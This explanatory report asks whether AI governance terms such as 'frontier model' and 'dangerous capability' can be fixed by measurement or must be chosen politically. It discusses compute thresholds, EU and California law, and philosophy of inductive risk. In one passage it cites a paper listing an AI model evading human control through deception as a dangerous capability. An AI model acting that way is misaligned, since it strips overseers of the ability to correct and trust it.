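# Can AI safety terms such as "frontier model" and "dangerous capability" be fixed technically, or only chosen politically?

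## What the terms do, and what fixing them would mean

Legislators, regulators and companies use these terms to identify the artificial intelligence (AI) models that carry special duties. A frontier model is among the most advanced general-purpose models, which can handle a wide range of tasks, though the exact test differs between definitions. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. In the European Union's AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. In American state laws, "catastrophic risk" means the risk of harm above a stated number of casualties or amount of damage. AI developers use similar terms in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

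People do not agree on where these categories begin. For "frontier AI" alone, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions by relative capability, by capability combined with risk, by training compute and by mixtures of these, along with the view that the term is hype. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, governments said they would identify the thresholds at which risks from frontier models become severe, but according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody has yet published an authoritative and generally accepted set. Whether better measurement could end the disagreement, or whether somebody has to choose, depends partly on what "technical" and "political" mean here.

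### What depends on the definition

A research report can define its subject loosely. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, sets no threshold for model size or computing power, and lets the boundary move with the technology. A legal rule needs a more precise definition, because someone has to be able to tell whether it covers a given product. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the problems a vague definition causes. Companies may comply out of caution when they don't have to, or fail to comply by mistake and be penalized. The public gets weaker protection, more expensive enforcement and more litigation over the scope of the rule.

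In California, an AI developer's legal duties depend partly on a compute threshold. Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model that can serve as the base for many applications) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained such a model or started to, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company whose models all stay below the threshold is not a frontier developer, however capable those models are. "Large" frontier developers must write, implement and publish a safety framework. The law's other requirements include transparency reports, the sharing of catastrophic risk assessments, the reporting of critical safety incidents and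 protection for whistleblowers, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

Classifying a model as higher-risk changes its provider's duties less sharply in the European Union, because providers of ordinary general-purpose models already have to document them and comply with copyright law. A provider whose model presents systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and attack. The change is greater for developers of free and open-source models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these models can be exempt from some of the basic duties, but not from the additional ones if they present systemic risk.

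### The parts of a threshold

Most of these boundaries are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity of interest with a value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds that value. To judge a threshold, one also has to know which duties it triggers and which body can change it.

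The quantity may describe the developer, such as its number of employees, or the resources used to build the model, such as computing power. It may also describe the model itself, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws, or the model's impact, such as its number of users. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to start from the purpose of the rule. A headcount makes sense for sparing start-ups, but it is a poor way to find risky models, since small organisations (their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek) can build very influential ones. The choice also depends on when the rule must apply. A developer can estimate computing power before training begins, but it learns test results only afterwards and user numbers only after release, so a rule about how to conduct the training cannot depend on user numbers.

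The value is the number that divides the range, and moving it changes the law just as changing the quantity does. Heim and Koessler (2024) found in *Training Compute Thresholds* that in July 2024 the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations probably covered several existing models, while an American threshold ten times higher probably covered none.

How precise a threshold needs to be, and how much it matters if the number is arbitrary, depends on the duties it triggers. Heim and Koessler propose that crude measures should trigger only cheap and reversible requirements, and that costly ones should wait for better measures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the same point with two cases. A misplaced threshold does little damage if crossing it means registering a model with the government, but if crossing it means a ban on certain kinds of release, the regulator needs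 a careful analysis of costs and benefits and the power to adapt the criteria.

A definition in a statute has the authority of a legislature and is harder to challenge in court, but only the legislature can amend it. An agency can bring more expertise to a regulatory definition and revise it more easily, although in the United States the required public consultation can still take several months to several years. The power to change only the number may not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to replace the quantity being measured, in case the old one stops tracking anything useful.

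### Training compute, and what it stands in for

Most AI thresholds so far count training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, a computer processes a large body of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation such as one multiplication. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at that rate. Performing 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take roughly 1,000 such chips a year, and 10<sup>26</sup> would take roughly 10,000. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because chips seldom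 reach their rated speed.

Regulators like this quantity because developers already calculate it for their own budgets and data centre operators can help check it. According to the law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, European guidelines allow it to be estimated either by tracking hardware use or by calculating from the model's design. Cost is a less stable measure. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at about $70 million, on what they call an optimistic assumption about rental rates, while *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts it above $100 million.

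Even a count of operations depends on a convention about what to include. Developers first "pre-train" a model on a very large dataset and then refine it, for instance by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task. The preamble to the EU Act includes the refinement in the total. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because in 2024 it typically took around 1% of the pre-training compute, and at most about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. That argument is weaker now because *A Frugal AI Framework for India* attributes current advances in capability to this later stage, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

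A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what a rule is really about, and compute is several steps removed from that. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, the measure of its errors on the data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, accept that all three correlations are imperfect. Researchers have documented the link between compute and loss in scaling laws. But capabilities can appear to jump while loss falls smoothly, and on some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. The link between capability and risk is the weakest, because it depends on things outside the model: how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, and how well society can absorb an attack.

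Training compute also becomes a less reliable guide to capability over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how better algorithms reach a given level of capability with less training, and how developers can use distillation, in which one model helps train another, to produce a model of comparable ability far more cheaply. A model can also improve its answers by computing for longer when someone uses it, and *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing compute thresholds don't count this computation. A threshold can therefore gradually stop serving its purpose even if every measurement under it is correct. Developers may speed this up by designing models to stay below the threshold.

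Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that decisions should ideally be based on limits on risk itself, but they judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable for this. They would use compute as a first filter and capability as the main trigger for safeguards, with risk limits helping to decide where to set the capability thresholds. Capability is a compromise, closer to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that capability thresholds mostly capture whether harm is possible and often neglect the circumstances that make it likely or unlikely.

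### What "technical" can mean

People who want a technical definition may believe that measurement can discover where the line lies, or that analysis can find the best line once someone has stated the goal and how bad each kind of error would be. Or they may simply want experts to choose the line.

A threshold can be discovered only if it exists before anyone sets it, as the boiling point of water at a given pressure does. Heim and Koessler come close to assuming this when they tell policymakers to ask at which values models "start to pose these risks". But they identify no such point when they discuss where to set the number, and instead compare three options. A threshold above the current frontier concentrates on the few most novel models and may miss dangerous ones; one at the frontier also covers the most advanced existing models; one below it provides a margin of safety but burdens developers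 whose models later prove harmless. The general reason, according to Bommasani and colleagues, is that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides the range in two. Some thresholds might still be discoverable, since a particular ability might arrive abruptly, but someone would have to show that the jump occurs and that it matters for harm.

The claim about analysis is stronger, as an example from medicine shows. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) deals with software that advises whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal order of offers to patients or leave it. Let *p* be the probability that the kidney belongs in the normal order. Suppose wrongly keeping a kidney in the order counts as a loss of 1 unit, and wrongly removing one as a loss of *β* units. Keeping it then has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and removing it an expected loss of *βp*. The two are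 equal at *p* = 1/(1 + *β*), so the best policy is to keep every kidney with at least that probability. Once *β* is known, the cut-off can be calculated without negotiation. But as *β* rises from 0.1 to 9, the range the study tests, the best cut-off falls from about 91% to 10%, although no fact about any kidney has changed.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of AI models before release. A regulator that regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay should allow release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to 100. The paper calculates that a regulator starting from even odds needs at least 915 tests without a failure to rule out a harm that occurs once in a hundred tries, and 92,097 for one that occurs once in ten thousand. Such calculations can usefully show that a stated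 tolerance for risk demands more testing than anyone carries out, but they take the figure of 100 as an input. Koessler and colleagues list the judgements behind such a figure: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They call the trade-offs normative, and philosophers dispute whether experts can keep such judgements out of even their factual findings.

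The demand that experts choose is a claim about who should have the authority to decide. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) wants NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to build agreement among researchers on questions such as thresholds, which it calls "tightly connected to the state of science". It concedes that researchers currently disagree: some support compute thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies, and others accept them only in combination with more direct measures of risk. The proposal is most persuasive where experts can find a rule that does better on one count and no worse on any other, as the paper hopes a combination of compute and test results might, because choosing such a rule doesn't require weighing one person's loss against another's. Where a stricter rule means fewer accidents but slower products, experts can't determine from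 their knowledge of how models work how much delay an averted accident is worth.

### What "political" can mean

"Political" is no more precise. It can mean that a decision involves a choice among values, that elected bodies should make it, or that it results from bargaining between interests. Decisions often fit one of these meanings but not another. A company deciding how much risk to accept before a release chooses among values without any voter taking part. An elected legislature may copy a number from a technical paper with hardly any discussion of what is at stake. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to set limits on risk, but regulators are mostly appointed officials. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that a very broad grant of power would let such officials decide at their discretion which models count as frontier, creating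 a problem of democratic accountability.

The bargaining is easiest to see in California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The version the state Senate passed that May covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, *or* with enough compute to perform about as well as such a model would have in 2024. Stakeholders objected that the bill would stifle innovation. The final version covered models that exceeded both 10<sup>26</sup> operations *and* $100 million in training cost. The earlier wording would have covered more efficient models as algorithms improved, while the final wording would have stopped covering some large models as computing became cheaper. Groups favouring regulation also had influence. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists three organisations, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project,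 as the source of that bill. This doesn't make either definition wrong, since bargaining can reveal drawbacks that the drafters overlooked, but it can also protect whoever lobbied hardest.

A single definition can therefore be technical in one respect and political in another, and four questions help to separate the two. Was the definition meant to capture a harm, an ability or simply the newest models? What did anyone actually measure? Did the measurement leave open where to draw the line, how to weigh false positives against false negatives, or which proxy to use? Who decided whatever was left open, by what authority and under pressure from whom?

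## Arguments that analysis cannot settle such definitions, and the replies

Philosophers and political scientists developed most of the arguments that analysis cannot settle such definitions before AI regulation existed, for disputes over what counts as a fair share, a work of art or a safe dose of a chemical. Some show that people have to choose among reasonable definitions. Others show only that nobody has the facts a definition would need, and a regulator who lacks facts should respond differently from one who has to choose between values.

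### Goals and concepts with several readings

People on opposite sides of a policy dispute often claim to want the same thing. *Policy Paradox*, by the political scientist Deborah Stone (2012), illustrates this with a teacher who wants to divide a chocolate cake equally. Stone lists nine objections to giving everyone in the room a slice of the same size. Students who skipped the class would have come if they had known about the cake. High achievers want the slices to depend on a quiz, and professors want them to depend on academic rank. The men, a third of the class, want half the cake for men as a group. Students who got less at lunch want bigger slices to make everyone's whole meal equal, and others would give the shares of people who dislike chocolate to those who enjoy it. The remaining proposals are a free-for-all with equal forks, a lottery with equal chances and an election with equal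 votes. Every proposal makes something equal, but measuring the cake cannot show what should be equal.

Stone finds the same disputes in real policies. Under the American welfare reform of 1996, legal immigrants had to live in the country for five years before they could get Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Officials can check how long someone has lived there, but doing so doesn't justify requiring five years rather than two. Stone also describes the trouble institutions have when they try to measure an ideal such as merit. Critics of American university entrance tests complain that the tests favour families who can pay for preparation and miss qualities such as leadership. A test of an AI model's capabilities has a similar weakness if it covers only the easily scored parts of a dangerous task.

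A legislature that wants to treat AI developers equally has similar choices. It could impose the same duties on all developers that used the same amount of computing power, all whose models can do the same things, or all whose models create the same expected harm. A small company with an efficient and very capable model would avoid the duties under the computing rule but not under the capability rule, while the reverse might be true for a large company with a mediocre model. Stone applies the same analysis to security, liberty, welfare and efficiency, and to how people define a problem, for example by choosing what to count or what to name as its cause. If criminals steal a model and use it to attack a hospital, one can blame the developer's poor security, the criminals or the hospital's outdated software, and each diagnosis implies duties for a different party.

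Stone concludes that values rather than facts are the key to policy conflicts, and that scientific analysis cannot replace politics. The cake example shows only that the word "equal" doesn't determine who gets what. Once the class agrees that whole meals should be equal, it only has to count what people ate. A purpose also rules out some readings. If the teacher wants to feed the hungry, academic rank is irrelevant, just as a headcount is irrelevant to a legislature that wants to find risky models. The cake is also an unusually hard case because its size is fixed, so any larger slice makes another one smaller, whereas a more accurate safety test could both protect the public and spare harmless models.

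In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie makes the stronger claim that disagreement over some concepts can never end, although all sides have good arguments. He imagines teams competing in a bowling game without points, judges or a final match. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, others in height, swerve or spin. Supporters call whichever team they think plays best "the champions". They all regard the same earlier team as the model of good play, but they disagree about which of its qualities mattered most, and no general principle can decide between them. Gallie thinks that art, democracy, social justice and religious life work similarly. Democracy, for instance, can mean primarily that a majority can remove the government, that every citizen has an equal chance to lead, or that citizens continually take part in political life.

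Gallie sets out conditions that a concept must meet. People must use it to praise some achievement, and the achievement must have several parts that they can rank in different orders. The concept's standards must be able to change unpredictably, and each side must know that others dispute its use of the word. He adds two conditions to exclude words that merely confuse two different ideas. All sides must trace the concept back to an example whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their competition helps to preserve or develop what was good about that example.

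The terms in AI law only partly meet these conditions. "Frontier model" comes fairly close, since "advanced" is usually praise, the standard keeps changing, and people can rank computing power, test scores and range of tasks in different orders. But no original frontier model has the authority of Gallie's admired team. "Dangerous capability" doesn't praise anything, so it fails the first condition. "Safe" is a better candidate. Where the conditions fail, some of the disagreement may be simple confusion. If one person uses "frontier" for the models trained with the most computing power and another for those that perform best, they can stop arguing by using two terms.

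Drafters would still have to decide which of the two should trigger legal duties, but they can do that without discovering what "frontier" really means. Gallie mentions this option when he writes that philosophers have tried to discover a meaning that everyone can accept, to propose one that the parties agree to adopt, or to explain why the disagreement is unavoidable. A statute adopts a meaning, and it binds even people who would have preferred a different one. Gallie also suspected that no purely descriptive concept could satisfy his conditions, so a count of arithmetic operations is not contested in his sense, even if people dispute a law that relies on it.

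A looser sense of "contested" is more useful here, in which a term is contested if its users agree that it matters but disagree, for reasons of value, about what it covers. "Dangerous capability" and "catastrophic risk" are contested in this sense. Some definitions of a contested term can still be better than others. In Gallie's example, a good performance or a shrewd comment can give a wavering supporter a sound reason to change sides, even if it leaves committed opponents unmoved. He hoped that people who recognised a concept as contested would learn from their rivals' criticism, but he also saw a danger that they would give up hope of persuading everyone and try to suppress their opponents instead.

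### Vague boundaries

Another argument starts from the ancient puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes one grain at a time. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the puzzle to AI safety, where people also lack an agreed boundary between safe and unsafe systems. They use three philosophical accounts of vagueness. According to epistemicism, an exact boundary exists, although nobody may know where it is. According to semantic indeterminism, the boundary depends on how a community uses the word, so Persians, Romans and various Greek cities could each have had their own cut-off without disagreeing about the sand. According to ontic incomparabilism, even a person who knew everything about the universe would have no objective basis for starting the heap at one number of grains rather than the next.

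How a regulator should define "dangerous capability" depends on which account is right. If the boundary exists but is hidden, the regulator needs more research to find it. If usage sets the boundary, the regulator should find out what the relevant community means by the term or negotiate a convention with it, and regulators in California and India could draw different lines without either being mistaken. If there is no objective basis for any one line, somebody has to choose one and defend the choice to the people it affects.

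Dobbe and colleagues link each account to an existing approach to AI safety and find all three incomplete. They link epistemicism to building systems that learn what people want by observing their behaviour. This works badly where behaviour gives few clues or where observing it would require surveillance. They link ontic incomparabilism to refusing some technologies, such as facial recognition, but doubt that refusal alone leads to a better alternative. They link semantic indeterminism to research on mathematical definitions of fairness, and object that this approach passes the unresolved choices on to designers or to the people affected. As an example, they cite the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which left the precise technical solutions to standards, other technical specifications or the provider's discretion.

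Dobbe and colleagues conclude that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve vagueness about safety, and that developers need to deliberate with the people a system affects and take dissent seriously. They borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Chang had a single decision-maker in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, and so regard such choices as political.

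The word "alone" leaves much room for analysis, and vagueness by itself is a weak reason to call a definition political. People don't mature overnight, but a legislature can still sensibly set the voting age at 18, because a clear rule is useful and several nearby ages would also do. The puzzle also affects only borderline cases. One grain is clearly not a heap, and a program that can only play noughts and crosses is clearly not a dangerous AI model. If all the possible lines between the clear cases were equally good for everyone, officials could pick one at random and nobody would have much reason to object. People object because different lines burden different groups.

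### The cost of being wrong

Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) argues from this risk that value judgments are part of science. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so scientists who accept or reject one have to judge when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should require much stronger evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they considered that sure enough.

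The same reasoning gives an exact rule for when to treat an AI model as dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, given all the evidence. Treating a harmless model as dangerous (a false alarm) causes a loss of *F*, and treating a dangerous model as harmless (a miss) causes a loss of *M*. Correct decisions cause no loss.

| Decision | The model is dangerous | The model is harmless |
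|---|---|---|
| Treat it as dangerous | 0 | *F* |
| Treat it as harmless | *M* | 0 |

As with the donated kidneys, the better option is the one with the lower expected cost. Treating the model as dangerous costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and treating it as harmless costs *pM*, so caution is the cheaper option when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a miss is 9 times as bad, it is *F*/(*F* + 9*F*), or 0.1. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it is 0.01. Two regulators can both read the evidence correctly and agree that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, yet reach opposite decisions because one uses the ratio of 9 and the other the ratio of 99.

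The rule assumes that people want the best result on average, which Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls the Bayes criterion. He also notes that a choice between two actions depends only on the differences between their results. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous, and would completely prevent a $1 billion harm if it is. A false alarm wastes $10 million. A miss costs $990 million, which is the harm minus the money saved on safeguards. The cut-off is therefore 10/1,000, or 0.01. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, the cut-off rises to 10/500, or 0.02. The cut-off therefore depends partly on how well the safeguards work, which is a question for engineers.

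Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists face inductive risk, the risk of error, well before the final decision. In the experiments she discusses, scientists give animals dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and compare their cancer rates with those of unexposed animals. Because unexposed animals also get cancer, the scientists need a standard for how large a difference must be before they attribute it to dioxin. A stricter standard produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both. Douglas argues that scientists also risk error when they decide which data to accept and how to interpret them, so they have to weigh the consequences of error in those decisions too.

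People who test AI models make comparable decisions about how many attempts to give a model, whether to count a half-correct answer as a success, and whether to attribute a failure to the model's inability or to poor instructions. Each decision makes either false alarms or misses more likely. But Douglas holds that values can affect how much evidence is enough but do not count as evidence. A tester who fears AI may reasonably want stronger proof of safety, but that fear does not justify reporting that a model passed fewer tests than it did.

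### Leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey accepts that decisions depend on how serious the errors would be, but draws the opposite conclusion from Rudner. He argues that if accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor who plans to vaccinate children needs more certainty than a vet who plans to vaccinate pet monkeys. If a scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the doctor or the vet may get the wrong advice. If the scientist reports a probability, each can apply their own cut-off.

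This is a good argument against a single all-purpose definition of a dangerous model. A false alarm does far less harm when it leads only to registration than when it leads to a ban, so the same probability could justify registration but not a ban. A body that tests models would inform both decisions better by publishing its estimate of *p* than by declaring a model dangerous.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that someone who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and that accepting a hypothesis involves value judgements. Jeffrey replied that accepting hypotheses isn't a scientist's job, even when they are about probabilities. But he considered this objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that the proposal presupposes a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, would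 be hard to carry out in practice, and doesn't resemble ordinary science. Textbooks on electricity and magnetism, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to each.

Two later objections have more practical force. Douglas points out that officials cannot weigh risks they never hear about. If scientists have already settled doubtful measurements one way or the other, the final probability includes those judgements, and nobody who sees only that number can undo them. She adds that people treat what scientists say as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of a mistake. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Steele argues that these advisers have to make value judgements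 for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. For instance, an evaluator who may report only "low", "medium" or "high" risk has to decide which probabilities to call high.

Testers can avoid some of this damage by publishing their raw results, explaining how they treated doubtful cases, showing how other treatments would change the estimate, and reporting a range instead of a single number. This makes many of their judgements visible, though not all, since somebody still has to decide which alternatives are worth showing. Testers also cannot estimate the probability that a model is "dangerous" until somebody has specified how much harm the word implies. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works better for a question such as "How likely is it that this model can complete this task?" than for "How likely is it that this model is dangerous?"

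### Questions that science cannot answer

The argument so far assumes that somebody can estimate *p*. In *Science and trans-science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) doubted this for a whole class of policy questions. He used "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. His examples include the biological effects of low levels of radiation and the probability of extremely improbable events.

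In his radiation example, experiments at high doses indicate that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, about one two-hundredth as much, would increase the rate by half a percent. To check this directly, an experimenter would compare exposed with unexposed mice. But for such a small increase to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, each group would need to produce roughly 300,000 mutations. Because mutations are rare, the experiment would require too many mice to be practicable, even though the question has a factual answer and scientists know which experiment would reveal it.

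AI regulators face a worse version of this problem when they ask how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. A tester can run a model thousands of times, but nobody can rerun a year of world history to see how often somebody uses the model to start an epidemic. The answer also depends on what that person could have done without the model.

Weinberg's category needs subdividing, however. In a letter to *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, a reader called the distinction useful but complained that Weinberg had mixed questions that the institutions of science inherently cannot answer with those that scientists cannot answer yet. With enough time, money and volunteers, researchers can find out whether a model helps untrained people with laboratory work. A regulator can fund that research and set a provisional threshold in the meantime. Researchers may never be able to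 determine the annual probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, so waiting for that answer amounts to deciding not to regulate.

Acting without a relevant fact usually requires a value judgement, even though the missing fact is not itself one. Jeffrey discusses the statistician Abraham Wald's "minimax" rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad when nobody can justify a probability. In the table above, the worst possible loss is *F* from treating a model as dangerous and *M* from treating it as harmless. If *M* is larger, the rule requires treating every model as dangerous, including those that nobody has particular reason to suspect. Jeffrey regards this as extreme pessimism, but he accepts that such caution is sometimes right and says that nobody has explained when. A government that adopts or rejects the minimax rule is therefore making a choice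 that the evidence does not determine.

Experts more often have an imprecise estimate than no estimate at all. An estimate that a probability lies between 0.1% and 0.5% is precise enough for a regulator with a cut-off of 1%. Imprecision causes trouble when the range includes the cut-off, and then more research may help.

### How much a disagreement over costs matters

If everyone agrees on *F* and *M*, the cut-off can be calculated, and only the estimate of *p* is left to dispute. This is the best case for a technical definition, but that agreement is hard to reach. A false alarm burdens the developer, its investors and the people who would have used the model, while a miss may kill people who never used it. To put both losses into one ratio, somebody has to compare harms to different people and decide whether to count people in other countries or future generations. Stone's objection about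 who counts as a recipient of the cake applies here too.

But people can often agree on a decision without agreeing on the ratio. The regulators with cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.01 make the same decision about a model unless *p* falls between those values, and good evidence can move *p* out of that range. Suppose a hypothetical model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a test correctly classifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones. If the test indicates danger, the probability rises to 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%, and both regulators impose safeguards. If it indicates no danger, the probability falls to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.855), or about 0.6%, and neither does. With a test that is right only 70% of the time, a result of "no danger" leaves a probability of about 2.2%, and the regulators still disagree.

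The ratio also matters less if risk rises abruptly with capability. Another invented example shows by how much. Let *s* be a model's score on some measure of capability and let *c* be the score at which the model is as likely to be dangerous as not. Suppose the probability of danger follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

*p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*k*(*s* − *c*)</sup>).

The number *k* sets how steep the curve is. Solving for the score gives *s* = *c* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*k*, where ln is the natural logarithm. A cut-off of 0.1 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9 and a score of about *c* − 2.2/*k*. A cut-off of 0.01 corresponds to odds of 1 to 99 and a score of about *c* − 4.6/*k*. The two scores are therefore ln(11)/*k*, or about 2.4/*k*, points apart.

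This gives a gap of 1.2 points on a steep curve with *k* = 2, and 12 points on a shallow one with *k* = 0.2. If the best models improve by 15 points a year, they cross the steep gap in about one month and the shallow gap in almost ten. The two regulators disagree equally in both cases about how bad a miss would be. But on the steep curve, the stricter one imposes safeguards only about a month earlier, and an ordinary delay in passing a law could cancel that difference. On the shallow curve, several generations of models might be released before the more lenient regulator acts.

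So the reply about sharp jumps holds where the curve is steep, but someone has to show that it is. A single uplift study, which compares how people perform with a model and with a stated alternative such as the internet alone, gives at most one point on the curve, so it cannot be used to estimate the slope. A sudden improvement on a test is not enough to show steepness either, because the probability of serious harm may rise much more gradually than the score.

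Researchers also have to know where the jump is. If danger begins abruptly at a score nobody knows, the regulator's probability that a model is dangerous is the probability that the jump lies below the model's score. If the regulator's uncertainty about the location follows the shallow curve, with *k* = 0.2, the two cut-offs are again 12 points apart, even though the real change is sudden. Research that narrowed the uncertainty until it followed the steep curve would cut the disagreement from almost ten months to about one, without changing anyone's view of how bad a miss would be.

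## "Frontier": a category defined by comparison with the best models

Nobody knows at what score a model becomes dangerous, so many people define "frontier" by comparing models with one another. Ranking models is far easier than estimating how likely a catastrophe is. But a model's rank doesn't measure how much harm it could do, and most of the researchers who first proposed regulating "frontier AI" in 2023 were concerned about harm.

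### How the definition moved from danger to rank

The term is older than the debate about regulation. People were calling the large models behind chatbots "frontier AI" as early as 2018, according to *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024). Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) tied the term to risk in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defining frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon and evading human control through deception. They admitted that the threshold for "sufficiently dangerous" was unclear and that their definition was too imprecise for a regulation.

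They wrote "could" because many of their proposed precautions have to start before anyone can test the finished model, and no method reliably predicts what a planned model will be able to do. As a practical substitute, they suggested looking for models that advance the state of the art, because a model that outdoes all earlier ones may have abilities that nobody has checked. Some of them preferred to make this the definition itself, and to count any work that aims at new and broad capabilities as frontier development. A regulator could then identify frontier development without first judging how dangerous the resulting model would be.

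The British government defined frontier AI relative to existing models when it prepared the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition no longer included danger, although danger was still the reason for holding the summit.

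Defining "frontier" by comparison with the best models changed which models counted. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. Three months earlier, Anderljung and colleagues had written that the foundation models then in use didn't yet appear to have capabilities that posed severe risks, and that regulators should be prudent about the next generation. The models behind these chatbots therefore counted as frontier models when compared with other models, but probably wouldn't have under a definition based on danger.

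Neither definition covers specialised systems, however dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues mention a drug-discovery system that produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers told it to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. Under their definition it isn't a frontier model, because it does only one thing, and they would leave such systems to more targeted rules. The British discussion paper leaves out AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, although the summit's scope did include some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* counts models at the forefront of specialised fields as frontier AI. No test can show whether specialised systems belong in the category, because that depends on what the category is for.

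### A year behind the best

Read strictly, "match or exceed" covers only the models in first place. Two other definitions allow a lag of about a year.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies fund through membership fees. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use either standard performance tests, called benchmarks, or assessments of high-risk capabilities. A mediocre chatbot that was unusually good at attacking computer networks might therefore qualify.

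The Forum uses this test to decide who can join. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition wider than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work. That is a sensible reason for a membership rule, but it has nothing to do with how long a model remains hazardous.

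*Frontier AI Auditing* uses a similar lag for a more burdensome purpose. It proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information should examine companies whose general-purpose systems are at most a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. It presents the year as an example of a fixed lag and offers no measurement to support it over six months or two years. A longer lag helps a company that wants to join the Forum but hurts one that wants to avoid an audit.

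### Counting the models

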